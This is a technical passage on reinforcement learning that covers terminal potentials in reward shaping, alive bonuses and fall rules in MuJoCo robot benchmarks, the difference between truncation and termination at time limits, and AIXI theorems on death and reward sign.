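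The problem also affects tasks with several agents. In a two-step game that Grześ analyses, two agents can reach outcomes worth 10, −10 or 9. No stable pair of strategies leads to −10, because one agent could switch and get 9 instead. Giving the −10 outcome a large enough potential makes a pair that leads there stable. Every episode has the same length, so the error comes entirely from the state in which the episode ends.

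Without discounting, the rule can be looser. Grześ shows that if γ = 1 and every episode reaches some goal, giving all goals the same potential doesn't change which policy is best, because the remainder is the same constant for every policy. This is why Klassen's row works even though its goal has a potential of 9.

### How a potential turns into a survival term

If every final state has the same potential Φ_T, forgetting to set it to zero has the same effect as assigning termination a value of Φ_T, which Yin and colleagues tune on purpose. The survival weight is therefore −Φ_T, which rewards ending the episode early if Φ_T is positive and surviving if it is negative.

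A constant potential gives the cleanest case. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with Φ = c/(γ − 1) in every state, since

γΦ − Φ = (γ − 1)Φ = c

If the final state also has this potential, the agent receives c on every living step, including the last. The survival weight is −Φ_T = c/(1 − γ), the same as for the alive bonus, so an alive bonus is potential-based shaping without Grześ's correction.

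With the correction, the shaping reward on the last step is 0 − Φ = c/(1 − γ) instead of c. This equals the usual bonus c plus a terminal value of c/(1 − γ), discounted by one step, and that terminal value cancels the survival term. For the parcel robot with γ = 0.95 and c = 0.5, the shaping reward is 0.5 on each earlier step and 10 on the last. All four policies in the earlier table gain exactly 10, so the shortcut is the best choice again. At γ = 1, no constant potential can produce a bonus, because γΦ − Φ is zero.

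Potentials that vary between states contain a similar bonus. The shaping reward splits into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = γ[Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s)

The first part rewards progress. The second subtracts reward for each step spent in s, or adds it if Φ(s) is negative. Müller and Kudenko find that this has a practical drawback. At γ = 0.99, an agent in a state with potential 100 must raise its potential by more than 1.01 in one step to get a positive shaping reward. At −100, it can lose up to the same amount and still get a positive shaping reward.

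Negative potentials are common because the negative of the distance to the goal is an obvious choice. Suppose the parcel robot's potential is −10 times the number of steps left on the shortest path, so that it starts at −50 and reaches 0 on delivery. Without shaping, standing still forever and falling at once both earn nothing. With shaping, standing still earns 2.5 per step, for a discounted total of 50, while falling at once earns only 2.5 in total if the final state keeps the potential of −50.

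The remainder also changes which route the robot takes. A robot that slips on the third step of the shortcut ends two steps from delivery, at a potential of −20, which lowers the shortcut's expected return by 0.2 × 0.95^3 × 20 = 3.43. Leaving out the 50 that both routes gain from the starting state, the shortcut now returns 3.09 and the safe route still returns 3.77, so the robot takes the safe route. The engineer meant only to point the robot towards the door, but also gave it a reason to avoid falls. The engineer may well want that, but if the potential changes by less than about 8 per step of distance, the robot still takes the shortcut.

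After the correction, the reward log looks odd because the robot earns more for falling than for completing a delivery. When it slips on the third step, its potential goes from −30 to 0, so it earns 30. The first two steps earned 12 and 11.5, and the discounted sum of the three rewards is 50, as it should be. Successful delivery from one step away earns only 20, made up of the delivery reward of 10 and a shaping reward of 10. An engineer who saw the reward of 30 for falling might well mistake it for a bug and put the survival term back.

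### Keeping the remainder on purpose

Zeroing the final potential has a drawback in tasks that reward the agent only at a goal, the setting that Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) consider in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*. All episodes from the same start that miss the goal then have the same return, however close the agent came. The shaping can still influence the order in which the agent tries things, but it gives no lasting preference for near misses.

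One method keeps non-zero final potentials and trains two learners on the same experience. The first learner trains with shaping and chooses the actions. The second trains on the original reward alone and provides the final policy. The second learner converges to the optimal policy if there is enough exploration and its algorithm can learn from another policy's actions. Any survival term introduced by shaping affects only the data the learners train on.

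Grześ also uses the remainder in R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of its environment. R-max plans as if any state it has not tried often enough were a final state of very high value. Because these states count as final, setting their potentials to zero would remove all effect of the shaping on exploration. Grześ proves that non-negative potentials there preserve the algorithm's optimism, as long as the task's real, known final states still have potential zero.

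### Shaping as a choice of initial values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives another explanation of why shaping doesn't change the best policy. The paper compares two learners that store a value for each action in each state. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with values that are higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proves by induction that the same experiences cause the same updates in both.

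Suppose both tables have changed by equal amounts so far. The shaped learner's update includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because its reward does. The other learner's update includes the same quantity because its estimates for s′ and s are higher by Φ(s′) and Φ(s). The next change is therefore equal too. The gap between the tables is the same for all actions in a state, so any rule that depends only on differences between action values, as nearly all the usual rules do, gives both learners the same action probabilities.

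An agent gradually overwrites its initial values with experience, so a poor potential slows learning but doesn't harm the final result. A terminal state's value, however, is fixed at zero and never updated, so the equivalence requires its potential to be zero too. If it isn't, further experience won't correct the error.

For a constant potential, this means that adding c to every reward, with the correct adjustment to the final reward, is equivalent to lowering all initial action values by c/(1 − γ). A positive constant makes the agent pessimistic about actions it hasn't tried, and a negative one makes it optimistic. Wiewiora cites results showing that in deterministic environments, an optimistic agent finds a goal in time polynomial in the number of states and actions, while a pessimistic one may need exponential time. Müller and Kudenko note that Sun and colleagues' 2022 analysis of constant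 reward shifts omits the condition on terminal states.

### False incentives early in training

An agent can spend a long time pursuing or avoiding the end of its episode even when the final potential is zero. Müller and Kudenko look at the agent's first update, when all its values equal the initial value Q_init. For a step that doesn't end the episode, the target is the shaped reward plus γQ_init. If the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q_init, the estimate rises and the agent then tends to repeat the action.

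If Q_init is zero, only the sign of the reward matters. The parcel robot with the distance potential gets 30 for slipping and 20 for delivering, so both look good to it. Slipping looks better until the robot learns that staying upright at that point is worth more than 30.

Müller and Kudenko derive the condition a potential must meet to avoid this. With Q_init at zero, a step from state s into the goal gives the goal reward minus Φ(s), and a step into any other end gives the ordinary step reward minus Φ(s). The first is positive and the second negative only if Φ(s) lies between the ordinary reward and the goal reward. If the task gives the same reward on every step, no value of Φ(s) meets this condition, so all endings look attractive at first or all look unattractive, depending on the potential.

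They also propose shifting the potential of every non-terminal state by a constant, b/(γ − 1), which raises all ordinary rewards by b. The right b makes a neutral step look neutral, so the agent can follow the guidance from the rest of the potential. The drawback is that the shift also adds b/(1 − γ) to the reward on the last step, whether or not the episode ended well.

They tested this on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1, with γ = 0.95. For initial values of zero, the best shift is b = 1, which adds 20 to the last step of every episode. Only this shift let agents reach the optimal policy within 250,000 training steps, and it did not work in every run. Some runs converged very quickly, but in others the agent kept moving in and out of a square where an earlier episode had run out of time. The agent could not observe how much time had passed, so it presumably attributed the extra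 20 to the square. In theory these runs would recover with enough random exploration, but they did not within the 250,000 steps.

Cart Pole, the pole-balancing exercise, shows a larger effect. The agent earns 1 per step, and Müller and Kudenko added a potential based on the pole's angle. With shifts of zero or below, agents learned faster and reached better policies than without shaping. With any positive shift, performance stayed close to zero. At γ = 0.99 and a shift of 1, ignoring the angle potential, the reward is 2 for each balanced step and 101 for a fall. Balancing indefinitely is still better, with a value of about 200. But the untrained networks estimate most values between −1 and 1, so an early fall appears far better than continuing to balance.

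In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill and each step gives a reward of −1, the sign of the best shift was reversed. Agents solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and 1 gave the best policies. A large reward for ending an episode does little harm when the goal is the only true terminal state. The runs also didn't get stuck at cut-off points as they had on the grid.

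The shift does not change which policy is best, but in these small experiments it determined whether some agents learned at all. An agent that keeps ending its episodes, or avoids ending them, may therefore have an objective without any survival term. The grid runs suggest that training for longer would be a fair, though perhaps slow, way to check this.

### Episodes that stop without ending

Training code often cuts an episode off at a time limit, although the task could have continued. Grześ sets the potential to zero at this cutoff too, as do Müller and Kudenko. This is correct if the agent learns from the sum of recorded rewards, but it introduces an error if the agent bootstraps past the cutoff, using its critic's value for the next state.

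The critic of a shaped task learns V(s′) − Φ(s′), where V is the value in the original task. If the potential stays in place and the agent bootstraps, the two potentials of s′ cancel:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = r + γV(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the right target for an episode that would have continued. The table gives all four combinations. The last column assumes a potential of −10 everywhere and γ = 0.95, which give the parcel robot's constant bonus of 0.5.

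| Potential of last state | Critic's value for it | Target for the last step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Used | r + γV(s′) − Φ(s) | Correct if the task continues |
| Zero | Dropped | r − Φ(s) | Correct if the task ends |
| Zero | Used | r + γV(s′) − Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) | 9.5 too high for a task that continues |
| Kept | Dropped | r − Φ(s) + γΦ(s′) | 9.5 too low for a task that ends |

In the third row, the agent gets a false reward for reaching the cut. In the fourth row, the survival term reappears. Both errors change sign if the potential is positive.

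These errors can easily arise because shaping code often sits in the environment and bootstrapping code in the learning algorithm. Each part can follow a sensible rule and the combination can still be wrong. Using the second row for an interruption is also a mistake, because the agent loses V(s′) even though the shaping is consistent. Pronovost and colleagues' lunar lander learned to avoid emergency stops because of this kind of mistake.

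### Extending the guarantee to novelty rewards

Many agents receive an extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states. This reward depends on what the agent has already seen, so it can't be computed from a fixed score for each state. In 2024, Forbes and colleagues showed that the same guarantee holds for these rewards if the expected value of γ^(N−t) Φ_N − Φ_t does not depend on the action at step t. The potential Φ_t can depend on the whole history, and setting the final potential to zero is only one way to meet the condition.

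Their first method pays the novelty reward normally until the last step and then takes it all back. If F_0, F_1, … are the novelty rewards, the last step pays

−[F_0/γ^(N−1) + F_1/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ]

The discounted total is zero. The proof assumes that a novelty reward doesn't depend on actions the agent hasn't taken yet. That holds for most novelty rewards, but not for empowerment, which rewards an agent for keeping many future options open.

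Cancelling the novelty rewards at the end of an episode creates the reverse of the problem on Müller and Kudenko's grid. Novelty rewards are usually positive, so the last step carries a large penalty. Forbes and colleagues warn that the agent may at first learn that states near the end are bad, which gives it a temporary reason to delay the end. This is unhelpful if the goal is there. They reduce the problem by subtracting the average novelty reward from each novelty reward, so that the expected amount to cancel is about zero. A more general version cancels each reward after a fixed delay, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner.

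They tested these methods on DoorKey, a small maze where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The novelty reward was α divided by the number of visits to the current position in that episode. The table shows mean episode length late in training; shorter is better.

| Treatment of the novelty reward | γ = 0.99, α = 0.005 | γ = 0.995, α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
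| No novelty reward | 35.9 | 634.8 |
| Paid, never repaid | 37.3 | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end, average subtracted | 36.4 | 51.2 |
| Repaid at the end, average not subtracted | 37.1 | 634.7 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, average subtracted | 36.8 | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step, average subtracted | 36.9 | 37.5 |

In the second setting, an agent gains by waiting if its novelty reward is never taken back. Waiting one more step on a square it has visited three times earns it 0.025/4 = 0.006 and loses it about 0.005 of the goal reward. Taking the novelty reward back after a short delay removed nearly all of this wasted time.

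The episode length of 634.7 could mean that the agent was avoiding the penalty at the end or that it never learned to reach the goal. The agent without any novelty reward took just as long for the second reason. Subtracting the average did make the method work, which fits the warning about late states.

A second test used a cliff-edge grid where the optimal path takes 13 steps. An agent without novelty rewards learned this path in about 500 episodes, while one with plain novelty rewards needed about 4,000 to reach similar returns. Among the trained agents that received novelty rewards, only those whose novelty rewards were offset one step later found the optimal path in all ten runs. The other offsetting methods have the same theoretical guarantee, but not every run benefited from it within 5,000 episodes.

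Repaying novelty rewards at the end is harder in long episodes. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which agents rarely find any reward without help, and the agent never scored. The division by γ^(N−1) explains why. At γ = 0.99, a novelty reward of 1 on the first step requires a repayment of about 2.7 after 100 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000. Each version of the method was run only once, but the failure is unsurprising when repayments grow this large.

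Taking the novelty reward back after one step worked better, though still significantly worse than leaving it uncorrected. With this one-step delay, the version that did not subtract the average scored higher, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.37). Forbes and colleagues suggest that a bias towards long episodes does less harm in a game where all rewards are positive, but given that result, this explanation is only a guess. Another method fades the novelty reward to zero by the middle of training. Its scores fell sharply as that point approached and never recovered.

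The paper's own method, ADOPS, gives a novelty reward without subtracting it later. It uses separate critics for the game's reward and the novelty reward. If the game critic rates an action below the current policy's average, ADOPS lowers the novelty reward where necessary, just enough to keep the action below average overall. If the critic rates the action at or above average, ADOPS raises the novelty reward where necessary to keep it there. The total novelty reward can therefore depend on what the agent does, which potential-based methods don't allow.

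Over 20 runs each, all three versions of ADOPS significantly outperformed the fading method. A version that phased the correction in gradually also outperformed the uncorrected novelty reward (p = 0.038). The margin was modest and came from a single game, but none of the earlier methods had outperformed the uncorrected reward.

The guarantee for ADOPS assumes that value estimates are accurate and that training does not settle on a policy that could be strictly improved by changing one action. The correction also relies on the game critic's ranking. If that critic treats a time limit as the end of the task, it will wrongly rank staying away from the limit higher, and ADOPS will adjust the novelty reward to match that ranking.

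## Alive bonuses and time limits in simulated robots

In the 2010s, many researchers tested new algorithms on the same few simulated robots. Several of these robots earned a constant bonus on every step until they fell over. Their episodes also had a time limit, and a lot of training code treated reaching it as a fall. Both choices affect how much an agent loses when its episode ends.

### Three benchmark robots

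The tasks run on a physics simulator called MuJoCo and first appeared in 2016 in Gym, OpenAI's library of test environments. The Farama Foundation now maintains them in Gym's successor, Gymnasium. According to the foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, hundreds if not thousands of papers have used them, although the robot models date from around 2012 and are not realistic.

Hopper is a torso on a single leg that has to hop forward. Walker2d has two legs, and Humanoid also has arms. Farama Foundation's *Hopper* gives the reward for each step as

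reward = 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of squared motor commands)

The 1 is the alive bonus, and the speed is in metres per second. The Farama Foundation uses the same formula for Walker2d. In its Humanoid task, the bonus is 5, the speed is multiplied by 1.25, the effort penalty has a weight of 0.1, and there is also a penalty for contact forces. In all three tasks a fall ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 1,000 steps.

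| Robot | Bonus per step | Main conditions for a fall | Return for standing still | Survival weight at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | Torso at 0.7 m or lower, or tilted by 0.2 radians (11°) | 997 to 1,000 | 100 |
| Walker2d | 1 | Torso outside 0.8 to 2 m, or tilted by more than 1 radian (57°) | 994 to 1,000 | 100 |
| Humanoid | 5 | Torso outside 1 to 2 m | 4,728 to 5,000 | 500 |

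The returns in the table are undiscounted and leave out contact forces. The lower figures assume that the motors run at full power throughout. A standing robot has no forward speed, so the bonus is its only positive reward. The bonus equals 100% to 100.3% of the final return for Hopper, 100% to 100.6% for Walker2d and 100% to 105.8% for Humanoid.

Gymnasium lists a target score of 3,800 for Hopper. A robot that reaches this score without falling gets 26% of it from the alive bonus and has to average about 2.8 metres per second to earn the rest.

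Suppose a robot can run at 2 metres per second but eventually falls. Ignoring effort, Humanoid earns 7.5 per step while running, so it has to stay up for 667 steps to match the 5,000 it would get for standing still. Hopper's break-even point is 334 steps. Discounting reduces the loss from falling because it shrinks the later rewards the robot would miss. At γ = 0.99, the break-even points drop to 110 steps for Humanoid and 41 for Hopper.

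Before version 5 of the tasks, the robot earned the bonus even on the step when it fell. Removing the bonus on that step changes the survival weight from c/(1 − γ) to c/[γ(1 − γ)], or from 100 to 101 for Hopper. The Farama Foundation nevertheless reports faster learning after the change. One plausible reason is that, under the old code, an untrained critic's value estimates were as high for a fall as for a safe step.

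### The case for a bonus

Designers add the alive bonus largely to offset effort penalties. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), a simulated biped's reward is its forward speed, minus small penalties for squared motor torques and impact forces, plus a constant of 0.2. The constant for a four-legged robot is 0.05. The episode ends if the robot's centre of mass drops too low. According to the paper, without the constant, the penalties might produce a policy that ends episodes as quickly as possible.

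For example, a robot early in training might thrash about on the spot and incur a penalty of 0.1 per step. Without the constant, it would do better to fall at once. The constant raises its reward to 0.1 per step, so it gains by staying up. In the same paper, a biped also learns to get up from the floor, with no constant and a reward that is never positive. The height rule doesn't apply to that task, so the robot can't escape the penalties by dropping.

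This is a good argument for a bonus about as large as the penalties, but the benchmark bonuses are far larger. Hopper's effort penalty cannot exceed 0.003 per step, so its bonus is more than 300 times the largest possible penalty. Humanoid's bonus is 18 times its largest effort penalty. The bonus for one step upright equals the reward for moving forward during that step at 0.2 metres per second for the 2015 biped, 1 metre per second for Hopper and 4 metres per second for Humanoid. Moving backwards also earns a negative reward, which justifies a somewhat larger bonus, but hardly one this large.

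### Robots that stand still

The main objection is that the bonus rewards doing nothing. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) describes a method that makes random changes to a policy's weights, compares the total rewards, and moves the weights in the directions that scored better. With the bonus, this search found policies that stood still for a thousand steps. A slightly different policy might be closer to walking, but it is likely to fall early and lose hundreds of points, so the search moves back toward standing still.

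The paper also objects to the success thresholds used in earlier work on Humanoid. These were scores of 2,500 or 5,280, but a robot earns about 5,000 by standing still and slightly more by falling forward at the very end. The paper therefore used a threshold of 6,000, although a robot that stays up still gets five-sixths of that from the alive bonus.

To fix this, the paper subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for the final evaluation. The best version of the search needed an average of 1,973 episodes to score 3,120 on Hopper, while three rival methods needed 8,640 to 13,920. On Humanoid, it needed 142,600 episodes to score 6,000, compared with an estimated 130,000 for two of the rivals. The methods differ in many ways, so these numbers don't measure the effect of the bonus, but they show that simulated robots can learn to walk without one. The paper suggests that the bonus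 was probably meant for policies with random actions, which keep the robot moving even with the bonus.

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a two-legged walker with alive bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, using ten random seeds for each. They used another simulator, PyBullet, and TD3, an algorithm that trains a critic on stored experience, and they left the bonus out of the test scores. Walkers trained with the default bonus of 1 scored far higher than the others. With no bonus, the walker typically learned to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced but never took a step. They conclude that the bonus is necessary but has to be the right size.

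Standing still was a bigger problem when the policy chose target joint angles instead of torques, because a constant set of angles holds a pose and let the robot collect the alive bonus with almost no skill. For Walker2d, Reda and colleagues avoided this by starting early training episodes from a wider range of poses, then returning to the usual starting pose once the robot had a basic gait.

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) got a different result with the same algorithm, TD3, after removing the bonus from training on the MuJoCo versions of Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. Over a full episode, the bonus would have added 1,000 points each for Hopper and Walker2d and 5,000 for Humanoid. TD3 still learned to move all three robots when a fall ended the episode. When the episode continued after a fall, TD3 didn't learn to move any of them, with or without a memory of recent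 steps.

For these three robots, ending the episode after a fall mattered more than the alive bonus. Once a robot can move forward, a fall that ends the episode loses it the forward reward it would have gone on to earn. Early termination also keeps the agent from spending most of its training on the floor. The conflict with Reda and colleagues' results may come from the penalties. PyBullet also penalises collisions and joints near their limits, so an untrained agent there avoids more penalties by falling. Neither study tested this explanation by varying the penalties.

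The rule for ending episodes can change which algorithm looks best. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compares Gym's Hopper with a version from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of benchmarks. In the DeepMind version, the robot gets no reward after toppling, but every episode runs for 1,000 steps. The study found that neither the performance of algorithms nor conclusions about their usefulness carried over from one Hopper to the other. The DeepMind robot also has an extra joint, so the different ending rules explain only part of the result.

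### A time limit is not a fall

Termination ends the task itself, while truncation only stops the recording. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives a falling robot as an example of termination and an external time limit as an example of truncation. The critic needs a different target in each case:

termination: target = r

truncation: target = r + γV(s′)

Suppose a Hopper moves steadily at 2 metres per second and earns 3 per step. At γ = 0.99, its discounted return is 3/0.01 = 300. If the episode ends at the time limit, the correct target for the last step is 3 + 0.99 × 300 = 300. Code that treats the time limit as a fall sets the value of the next state to zero, so its target is 3.

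The robot usually can't see the clock, so the critic averages this wrong target with the correct ones. With a steady gait that makes all states look alike, one visit in T is the last, where T is the time limit. The estimate settles at

V = 3/[1 − 0.99 × (1 − 1/T)]

This gives 273 for 1,000-step episodes and 201 for 200-step episodes, instead of 300. A world model that wrongly predicts a small chance of ending at every step has the same effect, which also grows as γ approaches 1.

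These false zeros also reduce the estimated loss from a real fall. A Hopper that falls loses γV(s′), which should be 297, but with 200-step episodes and the wrong target, the estimate is 199.

The opposite mistake is to bootstrap after a real fall. The target becomes 3 + 0.99 × V(fallen), but the critic has no training data on what follows a fall, because the episode always ends there. Its estimate is extrapolated from similar states. If the robot was upright a moment earlier, the estimate could be close to 300, and falling would then barely lower the estimated return. The target would include future bonuses and forward reward that the robot can never collect. In Kobayashi's double pendulum experiment, one of the two algorithms did badly on positive rewards when it bootstrapped through falls.

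### What Pardo and colleagues found

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, brought these problems to wide attention. They separate two situations that need different fixes. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as when a robot has to get as far as possible in 300 steps. The agent should then see how much time remains, and the value should depend on it:

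target = r at every ending, otherwise r + γV(s′, time remaining)

In other cases the task has no natural limit, and the engineer stops episodes only to give the agent varied experience. The agent should then bootstrap at the time limit and use r alone as the target only when the task itself ends.

The two fixes produce different behaviour in a small grid where two corner goals give rewards of 50 and 20, each move gives a reward of -1, and episodes last three steps. An ordinary agent always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't reach it in time. An agent that observes the remaining time stays put if it can't reach a goal before the episode ends. An agent that bootstraps at the time limit heads for the more rewarding goal, however far away it is, which is correct if the time limit exists only for training.

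For the first situation, Pardo and colleagues tested PPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, with and without the remaining time as an input. They used 19 control tasks and 10 random seeds. Adding this input significantly improved performance and stability. At γ = 0.99, PPO without it often kept up at first and then levelled off, for example on Walker2d and Humanoid. As a robot improves, it reaches the time limit more often, so the critic is trained on more of the conflicting targets. At γ = 1, PPO without the time input often became much worse during training.

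On Hopper with a 300-step limit, the agent that observed the remaining time learned to dive forward just before the end. The alive bonus was the same at every step, but an agent that falls with k steps left can lose at most k steps of reward. Near the end, it therefore gains more from the extra distance than it loses by falling.

The ordinary agent at γ = 1 actively stayed in place and collected the bonus. The bonus made standing still worthwhile but was not enough to cause this behavior by itself, since the agent that saw the clock had the same bonus and learned to hop. Pardo and colleagues attribute the ordinary agent's unstable training to inconsistent returns, because the same upright pose could lead to 300 more steps of reward or to none.

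For tasks without a natural limit, "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" trained Hopper and Walker2d on 300-step episodes and tested them for up to a million steps. PPO that bootstrapped at the limit significantly outperformed ordinary PPO, even when ordinary PPO was trained with the usual 1,000-step limit. Bootstrapping gave the critic correct targets, so it could estimate rewards beyond the end of any training episode. Even a Hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps, or 1.6 seconds, learned to hop for at least a million steps, which is about two hours of simulated time.

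Another test had no alive bonus and no falls. A ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps and test episodes lasted 1,000. Bootstrapping at the time limit greatly increased the number of targets reached, so falsely assigning zero future value there is harmful even when survival is not at stake.

Treating a time limit as a termination also makes stored experience less reliable. As the policy changes, so does how often it runs out of time in each state, and training on old records then distorts the critic's value estimates. Pardo and colleagues repeated an earlier grid experiment in which larger replay buffers had made learning much worse. When they bootstrapped at the time limit, buffer size had almost no effect.

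Later studies also found benefits from bootstrapping at time limits. Reda and colleagues saw significant improvements with TD3, especially for a four-legged robot and a running cheetah, which reach the time limit more easily. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that, for legged robots trained on flat and rough ground, bootstrapping greatly reduced the critic's error and raised total reward by about 10% to 20%. The robots could also learn without it, so the mistake of leaving it out can easily go unnoticed.

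### Two signals instead of one

The old Gym interface made the mistake easy. After each step it returned a single signal, "done", for a fall and a time limit alike. A separate field recorded whether the time limit was responsible, but common training code ignored it and computed

target = r + γ × (1 − done) × V(s′)

From version 0.26, the interface returns "terminated" and "truncated" as separate signals. The Farama Foundation's corrected formula replaces "done" with "terminated", so it drops the next state's value only when the task itself ends.

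The engineer still has to choose between signaling termination and truncation. If a time limit is part of the task, reaching it counts as termination, and the agent should be able to observe the remaining time. The Farama Foundation lists a robot going out of bounds as a possible truncation, but if leaving the area means failing the task, it would be a termination. With Pronovost and colleagues' emergency stops, the code marked an interruption as a termination, and having separate signals would not have prevented that.

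### Survival rewards on real robots

Researchers still use constant survival rewards when they train robots in simulation for use in the real world. *HuMBLE* gives all three of its humanoids (two versions of Boston Dynamics' Atlas and the smaller Unitree G1) a survival reward of 30 per step, which is meant to lengthen episodes and keep the total reward positive. When the robot follows speed and turning commands, perfect tracking earns at most 10 per step, so survival makes up 75% of the best possible reward before penalties for things like jerky movement. At the paper's γ of 0.99, the survival weight is 3,000.

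A one-off penalty for falling could have the same effect as an alive bonus on which policy is best. To match a survival weight of 3,000, the penalty would have to be 2,970 on the step when the robot falls. PyBullet's benchmark robots can combine both methods, with a positive constant reward while the robot is up and a zero or negative reward when it falls. A penalty alone would not achieve one of *HuMBLE*'s two aims, which is to keep the reward positive on ordinary steps.

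That aim makes more sense here than in Hopper. In part of the training, the robot has to imitate recorded human movement. Each tracking term has the form

weight × [5 × exp(−error/10) − error²]

where the errors are measured relative to the normal variation in the recording. On the G1, the weights add up to 3.5. Perfect imitation therefore earns 17.5 per step, but an error of 3 on every term earns −18.5. Without the survival reward, a robot that imitates this badly would gain by ending the episode. With it, the robot still earns 11.5 per step before other rewards and penalties. A bonus of 30 is large, but so are the penalties that it has to offset.

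"Survival" covers more than staying upright. An episode ends early if the feet collide, if contact forces exceed 6,000 newtons on the G1 or 12,000 on Atlas, or if a body part sinks more than 3 centimetres into the simulated ground. During imitation, it also ends if the torso strays too far from the recorded height or angle. A robot that stays upright but drifts too far from the recording loses the bonus, so the bonus partly rewards good imitation.

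Some of these imitation episodes have a time limit of only 150 steps. For a steady gait at γ = 0.99, treating that limit as a fall would make the critic's estimates about 40% too low.

Despite the large survival reward, the finished policy followed a wide range of commands in simulated tests on the G1, rather than just standing still, and it did not fall. Its training started from a policy that could already walk, so it did not have to risk hundreds of early falls to discover a gait. But a comparison policy trained from scratch, with its own constant survival reward, also learned to follow commands. It practised on a gradually widening range of speeds and earned extra reward on every step for tracking them well. A survival bonus need not stop a robot from walking if the robot can find a way to collect both the bonus and the reward for following commands.

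## Reward signs that make agents prolong or end episodes

When termination has a value of zero, mostly positive rewards lead an agent to prolong its episodes and mostly negative ones lead it to end them, as in Kobayashi's pendulum experiments. Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) for an idealised agent whose model of the world doesn't need a terminal state. The same problem affects imitation learning, where agents learn a reward from examples, because the formula for that reward often fixes its sign before training starts.

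### Missing probability as death

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. At each step it picks an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It predicts percepts by combining every computable model of the environment, giving simpler models more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run AIXI, but its definition is precise enough to prove theorems about.

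Some programs in AIXI's mixture compute forever without producing the next percept, and no general method can identify them all in advance. The probabilities of the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. If two percepts are possible, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, 0.1 is missing. An agent that receives no percept has nothing to respond to and never acts again, so Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step.

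They prove that this is equivalent to a more familiar model, in which the agent has the missing 0.1 probability of entering a permanent death state where every reward is 0. The first model omits futures after death from the expected return and the second counts them as zero, so every policy has the same value in both. In the first model, the agent therefore behaves as if death were worth exactly zero, even though nobody specified a reward for death.

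Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, as long as some other action has a nonzero value. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever an action leads to it. In both cases, the agent compares the value of living with the value of death, which is zero.

The theorems apply only when death is certain. An agent with positive rewards may still accept some risk of death for a higher reward, as the shuttling robot did when its predictor underestimated the risk of the fast gait.

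### Why shifting the rewards matters

Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't change the best choice in an endless task, but it can for an agent like AIXI. Suppose one action keeps the agent alive with a reward of 0.1 per step forever, and another kills it. At γ = 0.99, living is worth 10 and death is worth 0. After the subtraction, living is worth −90 and death is still worth 0, so the best choice is the action that kills the agent.

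Death's value stays at zero because no rewards follow it, so there is nothing to subtract from. To shift it too, a designer would have to add an explicit death state with a reward of −1 per step. Death would then be worth −100, and living would again be the better choice. Without that state, death is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the usual range in this theory, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0.

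Martin and colleagues suggest that a negative reward range could serve as a tripwire, since an agent would destroy itself once it was able to. They concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard. They also caution that real agents may behave differently from these incomputable ones.

### An agent that learns it is safe

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to use its experience to estimate its chance of dying, which is difficult because it only ever experiences survival.

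Suppose an agent starts by assigning equal probability to two worlds. In one, each step has a 10% chance of killing it, and in the other it cannot die. It therefore first estimates the risk per step at 5%. If it survives 20 steps, the probability it assigns to the dangerous world drops to about 11%, and its estimate of the risk drops to 1.1%. After 50 steps the estimate is about 0.05%, even though the risk is still 10% if the agent is in the dangerous world.

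Martin and colleagues prove a more general version. For any computable environment that carries some risk of death, AIXI's mixture includes a safe counterpart, in which the percept probabilities are scaled up to sum to 1. Each time the agent survives a risky step, the safe counterpart gains weight relative to the true environment. Only death would be evidence against the safe counterpart, and the agent cannot update on its own death. Its estimated chance of death therefore falls towards zero along its actual history, whatever the true chance is.

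The theorem is about surviving agents, which may be rare. In the example's dangerous world, only 12% of agents survive 20 steps. Long survival was better evidence of safety in Fedus and colleagues' tests, where the hazard actually varied between episodes.

The result also doesn't extend to actions the agent never takes. If one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps and so never collects evidence about jumping. It can become certain that it won't die while still assigning a high probability to dying if it jumped.

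*Arrive and Survive* (2026) adapts contrastive learning, which trains a critic on which goals an agent tends to reach later, to tasks where failure ends the episode. Failure removes possible futures, so their total probability should drop below 1, and ignoring this drop makes the critic's estimates too high. The paper weights the critic's training by the remaining probability and adds a correction based on the logarithm of that probability to the policy's objective. In navigation and locomotion tasks where failures were common, this improved both survival and success at reaching goals.

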